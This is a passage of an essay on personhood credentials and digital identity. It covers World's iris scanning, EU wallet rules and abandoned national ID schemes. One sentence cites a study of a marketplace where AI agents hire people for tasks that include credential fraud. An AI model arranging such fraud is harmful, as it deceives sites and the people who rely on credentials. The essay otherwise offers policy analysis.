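The most obvious use is to prevent one person from posing as a crowd. In 2017, bots generated nearly 18 million of the public comments the FCC received on its internet rules, according to Adler and colleagues. A limit of one comment per credential would have made that very difficult without requiring anyone's name. Sites could also use credentials to give each person one free trial or to keep banned users out. An AI agent could show that a real person had authorised it, and a site could suspend that person if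 the agent misbehaved.

Adler and colleagues expect agents without a credential to look suspicious even if showing one is voluntary. They rely on the same unraveling argument as Peppet. If they are right, and the pressure extends to human visitors, personhood credentials could become compulsory in practice, much as the third premise predicts. This would still differ from universal identification, because the credential would not let anyone trace an act to a name.

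They also describe several risks. People without credentials could lose access to services, and people who don't trust the promise of anonymity could speak less freely. Issuers and large platforms could become too powerful. A dishonest site could trick visitors into uploading a passport by claiming their credential needed renewing. Bans would be harder to escape, which would help against swindlers but be harsh on people who broke a rule by accident.

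### World's iris scans

The largest attempt at this is World, formerly Worldcoin. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, co-founded it, so he helps both make convincing AI and sell a way to distinguish people from it. World's Orb, a metal sphere with cameras, photographs a person's face and irises to check that they are human and haven't enrolled before. The person then gets a World ID, which they use through zero-knowledge proofs.

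World's Orbs had scanned the irises of more than 18 million people by July 2026, and 39 million had joined the network in some form, according to Eightco (2026), a company that invests in World. People had used World ID proofs more than 475 million times in three years, or about 26 times for each person an Orb had verified. Those 18 million people are only about 0.2 percent of the world's population, so it would be impractical for most websites to admit only them.

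Regulators have objected mainly to how World enrols people. Torpey (2026) lists several rulings in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner stopped the scans in May 2024, calling the collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered World to delete the biometric data it had collected there, because World had induced consent by giving cryptocurrency to people who had their eyes scanned. The Philippine privacy commission ordered World to stop operating that October for a similar reason.

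The Spanish data protection agency suspended World's operations in March 2024 after complaints that it had, among other things, collected children's data. Spain's High Court let the suspension stand, according to JURIST's *Spain High Court reaffirms data protection agency's decision* (2024). That December, the Bavarian regulator found "fundamental data protection risks" in World's procedure, according to Biometric Update's *World does not comply with GDPR, says German regulator*. The regulator's president said that everyone who had given World iris data would be able to enforce their right to have it erased, according to NewsX's *Worldcoin faces EU crackdown*.

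A right to erasure is hard to combine with a limit of one credential per person. To recognise someone who tries to enrol twice, World has to keep something derived from the first scan. If people could have every trace of that scan erased, they could enrol again and get a second World ID. To address this, World has several computers jointly compare iris codes, which it says anonymises the data once it leaves the Orb.

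World planned to reopen in Spain in February 2026, offering subscriptions and other benefits instead of cryptocurrency. AEPD's *Advertencia* (2026), a formal warning from the Spanish agency, disputed part of the company's reasoning but didn't ban the reopening or impose a fine. World had argued that it wasn't processing a specially protected kind of data because it didn't aim to identify anyone. The agency replied that an iris code used to check that a person is unique could well be biometric data. It also said that World had to consider alternatives without biometrics, and doubted that users fully controlled data they could reach only through the company's app.

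Zero-knowledge proofs protect people when they use a credential, so they don't answer the regulators' objections to how people get one. An issuer that already knows its applicants wouldn't need to scan their irises.

### Tokens from a government wallet

Porcelli, an independent researcher, proposes such a system in *Clear Human Web*. EU governments must offer residents a digital wallet containing official identity data, with one set of data per person in each country. If every website requested that data, the same person could be recognised across sites, and every site would have to register with the authorities. In Porcelli's design, the wallet interacts with only one organisation, the token issuer.

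Anna's wallet proves to the issuer that she holds valid identity data, without showing her name, and gives the issuer a pseudonym. The issuer signs a batch of blinded tokens and counts them against that pseudonym. Her browser uses one token each time it starts a session at a participating site. The site checks the signature without contacting the wallet or the issuer, so neither receives information about the visit. An issuer could try to make Anna's tokens identifiable by signing them with a key it uses only for her, so her browser accepts only the key that the issuer has published for everyone.

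Porcelli wants the system to have five properties:

- A person vouches for every visitor and for the publisher of every site.
- Nobody learns from the system who reads or publishes what.
- Nobody can link two sessions by the same person.
- Each person can appear as only a limited number of visitors on one site in a given period.
- People may let software use their tokens within that limit.

The version that could run on the first EU wallets falls short on the fourth property, which matters most for stopping fake persons. Suppose the issuer gives each person 300 tokens a month so that they can browse normally. Anna could spend all of hers on one forum to appear there as 300 different people. Current wallet rules also let her delete her pseudonym and create another, which would entitle her to 300 more tokens. This version would exclude a bot that has no person behind it, but would do little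 to stop a determined person from running hundreds of accounts.

Porcelli describes a better version in which each person has one pseudonym per site and there is no token issuer. Wallets would have to support several kinds of proof that so far exist only in specifications and research papers. Even then, visitors would have to hide their network addresses, for example with the anonymity software Tor, because sites can use an address to link a person's visits whatever credential they show.

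### Rented credentials and AI agents

A credential that hides its owner is easy to lend. Idena, an earlier personhood network, made its members prove they were human by taking tests at the same time. According to research that Porcelli cites, 23 entities controlled at least about 40 percent of its accounts by May 2022, mostly by running hidden pools of members, whom they at best paid for access to their keys. Banks have the same problem with money mules, who let other people move money through their accounts.

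Credentials would still make large deceptions more expensive. Porcelli cites a study of a marketplace where AI agents hire people for tasks that include credential fraud, at a median price of $25. If renting a personhood credential cost that much, a thousand fake accounts would cost $25,000, whereas spammers once paid about a dollar for a thousand solved CAPTCHAs. Most spammers couldn't make a profit at the higher price, but a government trying to influence another country's election could easily afford it.

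Theft is worse for the victim when each person can have only one credential. Someone who loses an email account can open another, but if a thief gets Anna banned from a forum, she can't simply start again. Regular renewal limits how long a thief or buyer can use a credential. Researchers have also designed tokens that let a buyer steal the seller's underlying secret, which would make selling them riskier. Porcelli notes that nobody has yet adapted this idea to a system like his.

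People can also give their credentials to AI agents. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that in October World began offering banks a way to verify agents. A credential shows a site that a person vouches for the visitor, but not whether that person is typing. Ten thousand verified accounts on a forum could all be chatbots, each with a different owner. Credentials are therefore enough for a forum that wants to stop one company from running all ten thousand accounts, but they don't assure readers that a human wrote a particular comment.

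Adler and colleagues accept this limitation but argue that the scale of deception would still fall sharply. A swindler could have an AI agent run his one verified dating profile, but he would find fewer victims than with a thousand profiles. They are probably right about scams that depend on volume, but limiting profiles helps less in a romance scam where the victim has already moved to another app.

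### People without a credential

About 850 million people have no official identity document, and about 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite. Porcelli's design excludes anyone without a suitable device or a European wallet. World doesn't require identity documents, which could make it more useful to refugees, but people still have to reach an Orb to have their irises scanned, and an eye injury can make the scan fail. South warns that travelling to an enrolment site can be dangerous in some political environments.

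Issuers can also take credentials away. In Porcelli's system, a government that revoked Anna's identity data would stop her from getting new tokens, although she could use her old ones until they expired. Critics of China's internet ID fear something similar. A government can't use an untraceable credential to find out who wrote an anonymous post, but it could still revoke a known activist's credential. The effect would be severe if most websites required one.

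An issuer can abuse its power by giving credentials to people who don't exist. Buterin warns that a hostile intelligence agency might create millions of false identities. Sites couldn't easily spot them, because the privacy that protects real people would also hide the fakes. Sites could reject all of the issuer's credentials, but that would also shut out the real people who hold them.

### Buterin's case against one identity per person

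Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that a limit of one identity per person would erode pseudonymity even if the cryptography worked perfectly. People who write under a false name usually keep at least two accounts, one for friends and colleagues and another for what they would rather not share with them. Today an ordinary person can easily get about five Google accounts. If a social network allowed only one account per credential, people would have to choose between their public account and their private one.

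Anna also couldn't start over with a new account on the same site if someone connected her only account to her name. AI tools can connect accounts by their vocabulary, topics and posting times, and in principle 33 bits of information are enough to single out one person among everyone alive.

A government or an employer could also coerce Anna into handing over the secret on her phone, then use it to work out her pseudonym on every site. Buterin notes that the US government has begun to require visa applicants to make their social media accounts public. An applicant with several unconnected accounts can leave one out, but Anna can't, because the same secret links all of hers. Designers can make such demands harder to enforce by requiring the site's help to compute a pseudonym, but Buterin doesn't think this removes the threat.

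Adler and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They point out that a site could allow, say, three unlinked accounts per credential. Buterin thinks any fixed number is risky, because if everyone knows that each person has five identities, an official can demand to see all five.

He doesn't think charging for accounts is enough either. At a dollar each, a rich propagandist could buy 1,000 accounts for $1,000, while some poor users couldn't afford one. Ideally, he says, the total cost would rise with the square of the number of identities. If one cost a dollar, ten would cost $100 and 1,000 would cost $1 million. He wants the cost to rise this fast because someone with ten times the resources can buy ten times the votes in an online poll and also gains ten times as much from each vote, which makes the total gain a hundred times larger.

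No one knows how to make extra identities exactly that hard to get, but Buterin thinks a variety of issuers would come close. A person might have a passport, a Google account and a World ID, and each further kind of identity would take more effort to get. Someone without a passport could ask members of a community to vouch for them. Because people would have different sets of identities, an official couldn't know how many to demand. A person rejected by one issuer could also try another. IPTF's *Resilient plural identity*, a later article on an Ethereum site, points to Human Passport, which already combines several weak signals into a score to keep fake applicants out of funding rounds.

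Adler and colleagues also favour several issuers, mainly so that none becomes too powerful. But every issuer a site accepts raises the number of accounts one person can have there, and Porcelli shows that one careless or corrupt issuer breaks the per-person limit for every site that trusts it. Sites that have trouble with fake people will be tempted to accept only the strictest issuer.

Buterin considers the biggest risk to be that one kind of identity approaches 100 percent of the market, because websites could then require it and the advantages of variety would disappear. Nearly everyone in India now has Aadhaar, which suggests that this could happen. His argument gives reason to doubt that leaving names out is enough to protect anonymity, though it doesn't show that sites need people's names.

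### Familiar faces and voices

Personhood credentials do much less against targeted impersonation. A credential that reveals nothing about its holder can't show that a caller is Deborah Del Mastro's daughter. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a service for making digital likenesses couldn't use the credential to check that customers were copying their own faces. It could only suspend customers it caught copying someone else's face and stop them from signing up again.

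World now sells a product for video calls that goes further, and cites the Arup fraud in advertising it. According to Torpey, World ID for Zoom compares the Orb's photograph of a participant's face with a live selfie and the picture from the call. If all three match, a "Human" badge appears beside the participant. A fraudster faking the finance chief's face should fail this test, because that face wouldn't match the fraudster's own Orb photograph. The protection also depends on colleagues knowing what their finance chief looks like, so it wouldn't help someone who had never met him.

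One check keeps the badge active for 24 hours by default, and employers can extend this to 30 days. Someone who took over the account in that time might have the badge too. World also offers to install Orbs in clients' offices, where employees can enrol. An employee can decline a stranger's offer to scan her eyes in a shopping centre, but may find it harder to refuse when the Orb is at work and her colleagues all have the badge.

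## The EU Digital Identity Wallet

The EU Digital Identity Wallet is a phone app that holds official credentials, such as proof of identity, a driving licence or a diploma, and shows them to banks, public offices and websites. Every member state has to offer at least one by December 24, 2026. People who decline to use the wallet will have more legal protection than an employee who declines an Orb scan. The EU wrote limits on the wallet before launching it, whereas India launched Aadhaar without a law governing it and its Supreme Court spent years imposing limits afterwards. The wallet is therefore probably the best available test of whether law and design can limit the spread of identification.

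### What the law guarantees

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1183* (2024) contains four guarantees that bear on universal identification:

- Individuals get the wallet free of charge, and using it is voluntary.
- People who don't use it must not be at a disadvantage in the job market, in running a business, or in using public and private services. Other existing ways to identify oneself or log in must remain available.
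- A site that accepts the wallet may not refuse a pseudonym unless EU or national law requires it to identify the user.
- The technical system must not let issuers or anyone else obtain data for tracking people or linking their transactions, unless the user explicitly agrees.

Shops and websites must register before they can use the wallet. They must publicly declare which data they want, and they may not ask for anything else.

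The ban on disadvantages protects other ways of identifying oneself, but not the freedom to remain unidentified. A forum that asks its visitors for no identification today could start demanding either the wallet or a photo of a passport, and it would still be offering an alternative. The right to a pseudonym helps more in this case, since a visitor with a wallet could refuse to give a name. But that right does not apply where national law requires names. The regulation would therefore not stop a national parliament from imposing a real-name rule on social media, although other EU law might.

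Some organisations will have to accept the wallet. Private ones have to do so only when a user asks.

| Who must accept it | In which cases | From when |
|---|---|---|
| Public bodies | When an online service requires electronic identification | No separate date, so in effect once wallets exist |
| Medium-sized and large companies, for example in banking, energy, transport, health and telecoms | When a law or contract requires a login with two independent kinds of proof, such as a phone and a PIN | December 24, 2027 |
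| Very large online platforms | When they require users to log in | No separate date, so in effect once wallets exist |

These duties address a problem that American mobile driving licences still have, which is that people can use them in few places.

The plan for the wallet came about two years before capable chatbots reached the public, so AI fraud can't have been its original cause. The European Parliament and Council trace the plan to a Commission strategy of February 2020 and a request from EU leaders that October. They wanted people to be able to use services across borders and control their own data. They also mention identity theft and online fraud, but mainly as problems that a common system could reduce.

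AI may still give the wallet a new purpose, as in Porcelli's plan for anonymous tokens. A Commission discussion paper he cites also treats holding the wallet's identity data as sufficient proof that a user is human, as long as a usage limit prevents people from reusing it.

### Buying a bottle of wine

Suppose Anna wants to buy wine at a supermarket's self-checkout, where she has to prove that she is over 18. The supermarket has chosen to accept the wallet and has registered to ask only for proof of age.

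1. The till sends a request to Anna's phone, with a certificate that names the supermarket.
2. The wallet shows Anna who is asking and what they want to know.
3. Anna unlocks the wallet and approves. Her phone sends the statement that she is over 18, the issuer's signature, and proof that the credential belongs to this phone.
4. The till checks the signature. It can also download a list of revoked credentials to see whether Anna's is on it.
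5. The wallet records the time, the supermarket's name and the type of data in a log for Anna.

If everything works, the supermarket learns that Anna is an adult and who issued her credential, which probably reveals her country. The issuer and the state learn nothing about the purchase, because the till never contacts them about her. China's internet ID and the usual kind of Aadhaar check instead send every request through a central system. The company that provides the wallet may collect only the usage information it needs to run the service. If Anna pays by bank card, her bank will still know where she shopped.

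Anna can use the log to ask a shop to erase her data or to report a suspicious request to the data protection authority. But the log also records in detail where she has used her wallet, and someone who forced her to unlock the wallet could read it.

The issuer's signature is the weak point. In the signed credentials that wallets now use, the issuer scrambles each fact about Anna together with a random number, then signs the list of scrambled facts. Her phone gives the till the signed list, but reveals only that she is over 18, along with that fact's random number. The till scrambles the two together and checks that the result is on the list. It can't read the other entries.

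But the list and the signature are the same every time, so they work like a serial number. If Anna shows the same credential at a pharmacy, the pharmacy and the supermarket can compare records and discover that they share a customer. A study for Germany's consumer federation warns of this kind of tracking, according to Biometric Update's *Germany’s EUDI Wallet push highlights Europe’s implementation gap*.

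An issuer can stop the supermarket and the pharmacy from linking Anna's visits by giving her phone, say, 30 copies of the credential, each with its own random numbers and signature. The phone uses each copy once, so the two shops see nothing in common. But the issuer made all 30 copies and may have kept a list of them. If the supermarket has copy 12, and the issuer's list shows that copy 12 went to Anna, together they know who bought the wine. Porcelli points out that single-use copies protect her from shops comparing records, but not from a shop working with the issuer.

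| Who compares records | One reusable credential | Single-use copies | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two shops | They can link Anna's visits | They can't | They can't |
| A shop and the issuer | They can find Anna's name | They can find Anna's name | They can't |

With a zero-knowledge proof, the supermarket would never receive a signature that the issuer could recognise. Member states "should" build such proofs into wallets, according to the regulation's introductory recitals, but the recitals aren't binding. The binding articles require the system to "enable" techniques that prevent linking when the user doesn't have to be identified, but don't specify which techniques.

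For now, mainly the law keeps a shop and an issuer from comparing their records. Many companies will obey it, since they could face large fines. But legislators can create exceptions, and an authority with the power to demand records from both might not need one. A cryptographic barrier would hold even if the issuer, the shop and the police all wanted to identify Anna.

### The dispute over the technical rules

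The regulation sets out what the wallet must achieve, and the Commission fills in the details through "implementing acts". A committee of member states votes on these, but the European Parliament has no formal role. In February 2026, the Commission proposed changes to several of these acts. On March 10, ten organisations protested, including European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, and its Austrian member epicenter.works. EDRi's *The eID Wallet still doesn’t deserve your full trust* (2026) sets out four objections, and epicenter.works adds a fifth.

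The first concerned registration certificates, which tell the wallet what data a shop has registered to request. Without one, the wallet can't warn Anna that a supermarket asking for her name is going beyond its registration. The Commission wanted to leave certificates optional, which would let a company register in a country that didn't issue them and then ask users across the EU for too much data.

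The drafts would also have included a face image in every wallet's minimum data set. A clerk could compare the image with the person holding the phone. But, as epicenter.works' *Rejoinder* (2026) points out, the issuer's signature would also let anyone who obtained the image in a data breach verify that it was authentic. Parliament had wanted to keep biometrics optional but, according to epicenter.works, gave up its safeguards in negotiations after assurances that biometrics would not be an inherent part of the wallet.

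The remaining objections were about pseudonyms, tracking and large platforms. Pseudonyms would have worked only for logging in, so a site could have asked for a legal name immediately afterwards. The regulation forbids a system that lets anyone track users, but a draft on revoking credentials required only techniques "hindering" tracking. epicenter.works also feared that large platforms could meet their duty to accept the wallet by offering passkeys from Google or Apple.

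epicenter.works (2026) reports that the Commission withdrew its proposals before a vote planned for May 6 because of protests from governments. By its count, 14 countries wanted mandatory certificates and ten opposed mandatory face images. It calls the 14 a qualified majority, but that takes 15 of the 27 members, and its list includes Norway, which isn't in the EU. Still, the group included Germany, France, Spain and Poland, which have more than half of the EU's population between them. The Commission couldn't have won a qualified majority without them.

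On May 22 the Commission replied to the open letter. According to epicenter.works, it agreed with the aims of privacy and user control but kept pointing to duties already in the regulation. That answer is partly reasonable, because a shop that asks for too much breaks the law whether or not the wallet blocks the request, and the right to a pseudonym applies even if no technical rule repeats it. But the campaigners had the better argument on checking requests, because a customer at a till is unlikely to look up what the shop has registered, whereas her phone could check in an instant.

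The member states approved revised rules on June 18. That day, before seeing the final wording, epicenter.works announced a victory on certificates, a mixed result on face images, and defeat on the other points. The Commission adopted the rules on July 15. The table compares the campaigners' account with the Spanish edition of the main act, the European Commission's *Reglamento de Ejecución (UE) 2026/1731 de la Comisión* (2026). It also compares the account with the act on registration, whose recitals appear in Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/1730* (2026), and with the amended version of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2979* (2024), which covers the wallet's core functions.

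| Issue | What epicenter.works reported on June 18 | What the published rules provide |
|---|---|---|
| Registration certificates | Won: the wallet can now protect against excessive requests | Certificates follow automatically after registration, but wallets don't have to check them until August 11, 2028 |
| Face images | States must include one but may let people opt out | The image can be part of the mandatory data only from August 11, 2028, and the wallet must get explicit confirmation before sharing it |
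| Pseudonyms | Lost | One of the two paragraphs on pseudonyms is gone; the other requires a separate pseudonym for each site that requests one |
| Tracking | Lost | Each credential needs its own place on a revocation list, so that shops can't use the place number to recognise people |

The victory on certificates is therefore smaller than it seemed in June. For more than 19 months after the deadline for launching wallets, a wallet won't have to check whether a shop is asking for too much data. If the supermarket asks for Anna's name in 2027, she may have to notice the problem herself. Companies will decide during those months what to ask customers for, and they may be reluctant to give up data they have got used to receiving.

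The protections for face images are stronger. The wallet must warn Anna that she is about to share biometric data, and a pre-ticked box doesn't count as her confirmation. Shops must not keep the image unless they need it for identification under data protection law or another law requires it. These protections won't help much if her employer or a police officer asks for the image, since she may not feel free to refuse.

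The technical rule on pseudonyms now requires only that the wallet create one when a site requests it, but a site that wants real names has no reason to make that request. The regulation still forbids such a site to refuse a pseudonym and requires every wallet to be able to generate them. Without more detailed specifications, epicenter.works had warned, it might be impossible to certify any wallet.

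The amended rules also allow a small amount of tracking. The European Commission acknowledges in a note that, under one option for revoking wallets, the wallet's provider can work out how many credential issuers' servers a wallet has dealt with and how often. The provider must disclose in its privacy policy whether it uses this option. The information doesn't reveal where Anna shops, but allowing the provider to obtain it is hard to reconcile with a ban on letting anyone obtain knowledge of users' behaviour.

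### A late start

Most member states will miss the deadline of December 24, 2026. By mid-September, only three of the 27 had delivered a wallet, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). On December 2, Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reported that Gatis Ozols, a Latvian official responsible for digital transformation, had said that practically no country would be ready in time and that the Commission was still working on certification requirements. The two accounts may differ over whether a wallet counts before it has its final certificate.

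Germany plans to launch its wallet on January 2, 2027, and has set aside €79.3 million for the project through 2026. The first version will let people identify themselves and show credentials, but pseudonymous logins will come later, Biometric Update reports. Romania is among the countries basing their wallets on the German one. epicenter.works has suggested that, for wallets without pseudonyms, member states could register only services legally required to identify their users, which is a sensible precaution.

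Because of the delay, nobody can yet measure how hard it is to refuse the wallet. In a survey by IDnow, a company that sells identity checks, 51 percent of consumers in France and Germany had never heard of it.

### The EU's age-verification app

The EU has designed a separate scheme for proving one's age online. A dedicated provider gives the user's app a batch of attestations, each confirming only that the user is above a certain age. A website checks that an attestation comes from a provider on a trusted list. In the plain version, the app uses each attestation once, and the provider could recognise an attestation if a website shared its records. The preferred version uses a zero-knowledge proof, which the app may reuse until it expires. In April 2026, the Commission urged member states to make the scheme available by the end of the year, according to Porcelli.

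Websites that check ages this way don't have to register. That makes the scheme easier to adopt, but means no public register will show how many sites have begun asking for proof of age.

The scheme could make the wallet easier to refuse, because a social network that has to check ages can do so without it. EDRi worries that the wallet will instead become mandatory, since many politicians want to ban young people from social media and enforce the ban by requiring the wallet. A national parliament couldn't easily require it, because EU regulations take precedence over national law, but the EU's own legislators could amend the guarantee of voluntary use.

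Suppose the law requires a site to check every visitor's age, and the site offers three methods: the wallet, a face scan, or a photo of a passport. People who care about privacy may well choose the wallet because the other two reveal more. The wallet would remain voluntary and its share of users would grow, but adults could no longer visit the site without proving their age. The age-check law would have caused that change, and the wallet would have made it easier to accept.

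### What the wallet changes

The wallet will probably do little to increase the number of people with an official identity, since most adults in the EU already have one. Its largest effect will likely be to increase the number of activities that require some kind of proof. Many businesses have not asked for proof because checking a card takes time in person and is awkward online. A wallet makes asking almost effortless. The duty to register and the ban on excessive requests should limit how many businesses ask for names, but they will be less effective until wallets check the certificates.

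How easily people can refuse the wallet will depend on the alternatives. The law protects these, but banks and public offices will have to keep paying for counters that fewer and fewer people use. The alternatives are also needed as a backup. A member state must suspend its wallets after a serious security breach, and withdraw them if it can't fix the problem within three months. Even people who like the wallet would then need another way to reach their bank accounts.

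Whether the wallet makes people more traceable depends on what it replaces. Using it reveals much less than uploading a photo of a passport to a website. But until wallets use zero-knowledge proofs, buying wine with one could leave a more traceable record than showing an identity card, because the till receives a signature it can store, while a cashier who glances at a card usually forgets the name within seconds.

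The Commission has to assess how the wallets are doing within two years of their introduction. The European Parliament and Council list several criteria, including take-up, consumer demand and the number of services that accept wallets across borders, but they don't list how people manage without a wallet.

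## Countries that abandoned identity requirements

European legislators could still withdraw the EU wallet if its review goes badly. The argument's fourth premise is that societies seldom withdraw identity schemes. India is only a partial test of this premise, because its Supreme Court struck down some uses of Aadhaar but left the database in place. Britain, South Korea, Mexico, Australia and Switzerland ended or rejected whole schemes.

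The Australia Card, the first Swiss electronic ID and Britain's 2025 plan all failed before anyone received an ID. They are therefore weaker evidence than the other cases against the premise, which concerns systems that people already use. They show that voters and legislators can refuse an identity system, but refusing one is usually easier than removing it later.

### Britain's wartime cards

Britain introduced national identity cards in both world wars. The historian Jon Agar compares the two systems in *Identity cards in Britain*. In 1915, the cabinet wanted to know how many men were still available to fight. Once the register showed that there were about 1.4 million in England and Wales, ministers lost interest. People mislaid their cards, and the system lapsed in 1919.

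Sylvanus Vivian, the official who designed the second system, concluded that a card people had no use for would need "parasitic vitality", meaning it had to be tied to something they couldn't do without. From September 1939, anyone renewing a ration book had to show an identity card. The law allowed the register to be used only for national service, national security and rationing, but 39 government agencies were using it by 1950, and people were showing their cards to collect parcels and open Post Office savings accounts.

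Police officers had also got into the habit of asking for identity cards. In 1950, one stopped the motorist Clarence Willcock in north London on suspicion of speeding. Willcock refused to show his card, arguing that the wartime law no longer applied. He lost in court, but Lord Goddard, the Lord Chief Justice, said that using the law in this way "tends to turn law-abiding subjects into lawbreakers".

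The case prompted civil servants to work out whether the register was worth keeping. The register cost £800,000 a year and saved between £522,000 and £722,000, so even its supporters accepted that it lost money. They mainly argued for keeping it because reintroducing it in another war would cost a further million pounds. A new Conservative government ended the cards in February 1952.

Agar doubts that the end of rationing alone would have finished Britain's identity cards. The National Health Service was already using the national register to build its own, and could have become the next reason people needed to keep their cards. Britain abolished the cards but kept much of the information, and many people's wartime registration numbers became their NHS numbers. The repeal was therefore incomplete, though it was a real gain in liberty because the police could no longer demand a card from any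 passer-by.

### The card that 15,000 people held

The next British scheme came more than half a century later, with the Identity Cards Act 2006. The Act created a voluntary card backed by a national register, which could hold fifty categories of information on each person. According to Agar, Labour ministers had by then proposed identity cards as a solution to underage drinking, identity theft, illegal working, benefit fraud and terrorism.

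The government planned to put people on the register when they renewed their passports. A document leaked in 2008 advised against making cards compulsory for everyone unless absolutely necessary, but mentioned "various forms of coercion" that could increase applications. Critics who claim that voluntary schemes become compulsory seldom have such direct evidence of intent.

Britain was still introducing its identity cards when the Conservatives and Liberal Democrats, who had both opposed the scheme, took office in May 2010. About 15,000 people had bought a £30 card by then. The new government repealed the act, cancelled the cards without refunds and destroyed the register. However, it kept the cards for foreign nationals, who had little political influence, as biometric residence permits.

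### Britain's 2025 plan

In September 2025, UK Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced a digital ID that everyone starting a job would need, with the aim of reducing illegal migration. Nearly three million people signed a petition against it, according to Global Government Forum's *MPs urge UK government to rebuild trust following digital ID launch 'fiasco'*. In January 2026, the government said it would also accept other digital proof, such as biometric passports. Ministers denied this was a U-turn, and Full Fact's *Digital ID* quotes Starmer as saying the checks would still be digital and mandatory.

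The government then changed the main purpose of the ID from migration control to easier access to public services. According to Computer Weekly, Parliament's Home Affairs Committee thought this change would make the project harder to design. On July 18, two days before succeeding Starmer, Andy Burnham announced through a spokesperson that he would scrap the scheme. The official estimate of its cost was £1.8 billion over three years (Bruce, 2026, *Next UK prime minister Andy Burnham drops digital ID scheme*).

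In *Andy Burnham's ID card surprise is very unsurprising*, Dunlop and Rutter of the Institute for Government, a think tank, explain why the ID card plan was so easy to stop. It was in neither Labour's manifesto nor its spending plans. About 60 people were working on it, and they hadn't begun the technical work. Burnham had also been a junior minister responsible for the previous identity card scheme, so he had seen that scheme fail.

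Employers must still check that new staff have the right to work. Dunlop and Rutter expect those checks to become digital anyway, with private companies carrying them out, and the government's single login and phone wallet to continue. Croft (2026), whose employer sells such checks and gains from the change, reports in *Right to Work changes in new Home Office draft, coming 1 October* that the checks were due to extend to gig, agency and contract workers from October 1. In September, pubs and shops in England and Wales started accepting digital ID as proof of age. Big Brother Watch (2026), a civil liberties group, welcomed the choice but warned against letting digital ID become compulsory in practice.

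Britain has abandoned a government credential while requiring credentials for more activities. This is an important win for people who feared a single state database, but not for those who feared having to prove who they are more often.

### South Korea's real-name law

South Korea's case is closer to the worry about fake persons, because its law applied to online comments. From July 2007, websites with more than about 300,000 daily visitors had to verify the identity of anyone who wanted to post. In 2009 the threshold fell to 100,000. Legislators wanted to reduce insults and defamation after online mobs had hounded people in several cases.

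The evidence on whether the Korean law reduced abuse is mixed. The Korean communications regulator found that abusive comments fell from 13.9 to 13.0 percent of the total in the law's first year. Daegon Cho and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University found a larger effect, with swearing and similar behaviour down by as much as 30 percent overall. The reduction came mostly from people who posted once or twice, while the most frequent posters, who presumably set the tone of a forum, hardly changed. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the law's effect from that of other changes on Korean websites, including changes in moderation.

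In July 2011, hackers stole the details of about 35 million users from the company behind Nate, a portal, and Cyworld, a social network. South Korea had about 50 million people at the time. The stolen data included names, phone numbers and encrypted resident registration numbers, which Koreans keep for life. The real-name law contributed by giving Korean sites a legal reason to keep collecting registration numbers, but it was not the only cause, since they had been collecting them for years before the law.

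South Korea's Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the country's online real-name law in August 2012. It found that the law restricted speech without clearly reducing illegal posts, drove users to foreign sites that didn't have to comply, and increased the risk of leaks of personal data. In 2021, the court also struck down a separate real-name rule for comments on news sites during election campaigns.

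South Korea has not reinstated the website law, which makes it the best counterexample to premise 4 among these cases. But identification continued through phone companies, which became the usual way to confirm someone's identity after the government barred most websites from collecting resident registration numbers in 2012. Yoon (2026), in *Getting a mobile plan in Korea*, tells newcomers they will often need a phone number to prove their identity to banking apps, delivery platforms and government sites.

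The government has since tightened the check that all of this depends on. On July 6, 2026, it began phasing in face checks for people who take out a new phone line or move a number to another company. Park (2026), in the Korean newspaper ETNews, reports that the government wants to stop criminals from using phones registered to other people. A June report by the news site Newsway says it also aims to stop voice phishing, the Korean term for scam calls. Fraud is thus an explicit reason for the new requirement, though the original law had nothing to do with fraud.

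Opponents won some concessions. Newsway reports that tens of thousands of people signed a petition, the privacy commission recommended changes, and the government extended the trial period. Customers can also use a mobile ID instead of a face scan. On the first day, one dealer told Seo (2026), of the news site iNews24, that only one of 31 customers had gone through the face check. One shop is limited evidence, but the rule clearly was not yet hard to avoid there.

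### Mexico's three phone registers

Mexico has tried to register mobile phone users three times, always to fight crime committed by phone. The first register opened in 2009, when kidnappers and extortionists were using anonymous prepaid phones. People could sign up by text message with their CURP, the code that identifies each person in Mexico's population register. Hardly anyone checked whether the code belonged to the sender, and some people registered phones in the name of President Felipe Calderón. Extortion continued, and reports spread that the data was for sale. Congress abolished the register in 2012, while giving investigators the power to locate phones in real time.

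The second attempt, in 2021, would have solved the problem of false names by collecting biometric data, such as fingerprints. The national privacy institute and opposition senators challenged it, and the Supreme Court struck it down in April 2022, before the register had begun operating, as a disproportionate invasion of privacy.

The third is in force. A 2025 telecommunications law requires phone companies to link every number to a customer's CURP, but the companies keep the records themselves instead of sending biometric data to a central register. El Financiero's *Registro de líneas móviles en México* (2026) reports that the authorities extended and staggered the June deadline, and that prepaid customers who miss it will lose service. El Imparcial's *Luego de que Sheinbaum impuso el registro obligatorio de celulares con CURP* (2026) reports that by September, companies had begun blocking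 lines and thousands of people were looking into foreign eSIMs, which are digital SIM cards from companies abroad. An extortionist can presumably buy one just as easily, and the evidence that registering SIM cards reduces crime is poor.

Refusing to register a phone has more serious consequences than it did in 2009 because people now use their phones to verify their identity with other services. El Imparcial's *No podrás hacer estos trámites sin registrar tu celular con CURP* (2026) warns that customers whose lines are suspended could also lose access to services that send verification codes by text message.

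The third register has a narrower design than the second, so the 2022 ruling had some effect. But the third register may be harder to challenge, because since then Mexico has abolished the privacy institute and replaced its Supreme Court justices with popularly elected judges, most of whom had the governing party's support.

### The Australia Card and the tax number

In 1985, Bob Hawke's Labor government proposed the Australia Card, a national identity card meant to catch tax evaders and people who claimed benefits under false names. Australians would have needed it to start a job, open a bank account or claim a health rebate. After the Senate rejected the bill twice, Hawke called an election for July 1987 and won. Opposition then grew quickly, and support in the polls, once about two-thirds, collapsed.

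In September, a retired public servant named Ewart Smith noticed a technicality in the bill. Key parts would take effect only on dates set by regulation, and the Senate, which Hawke still didn't control, could veto such a regulation. The government abandoned the card within days.

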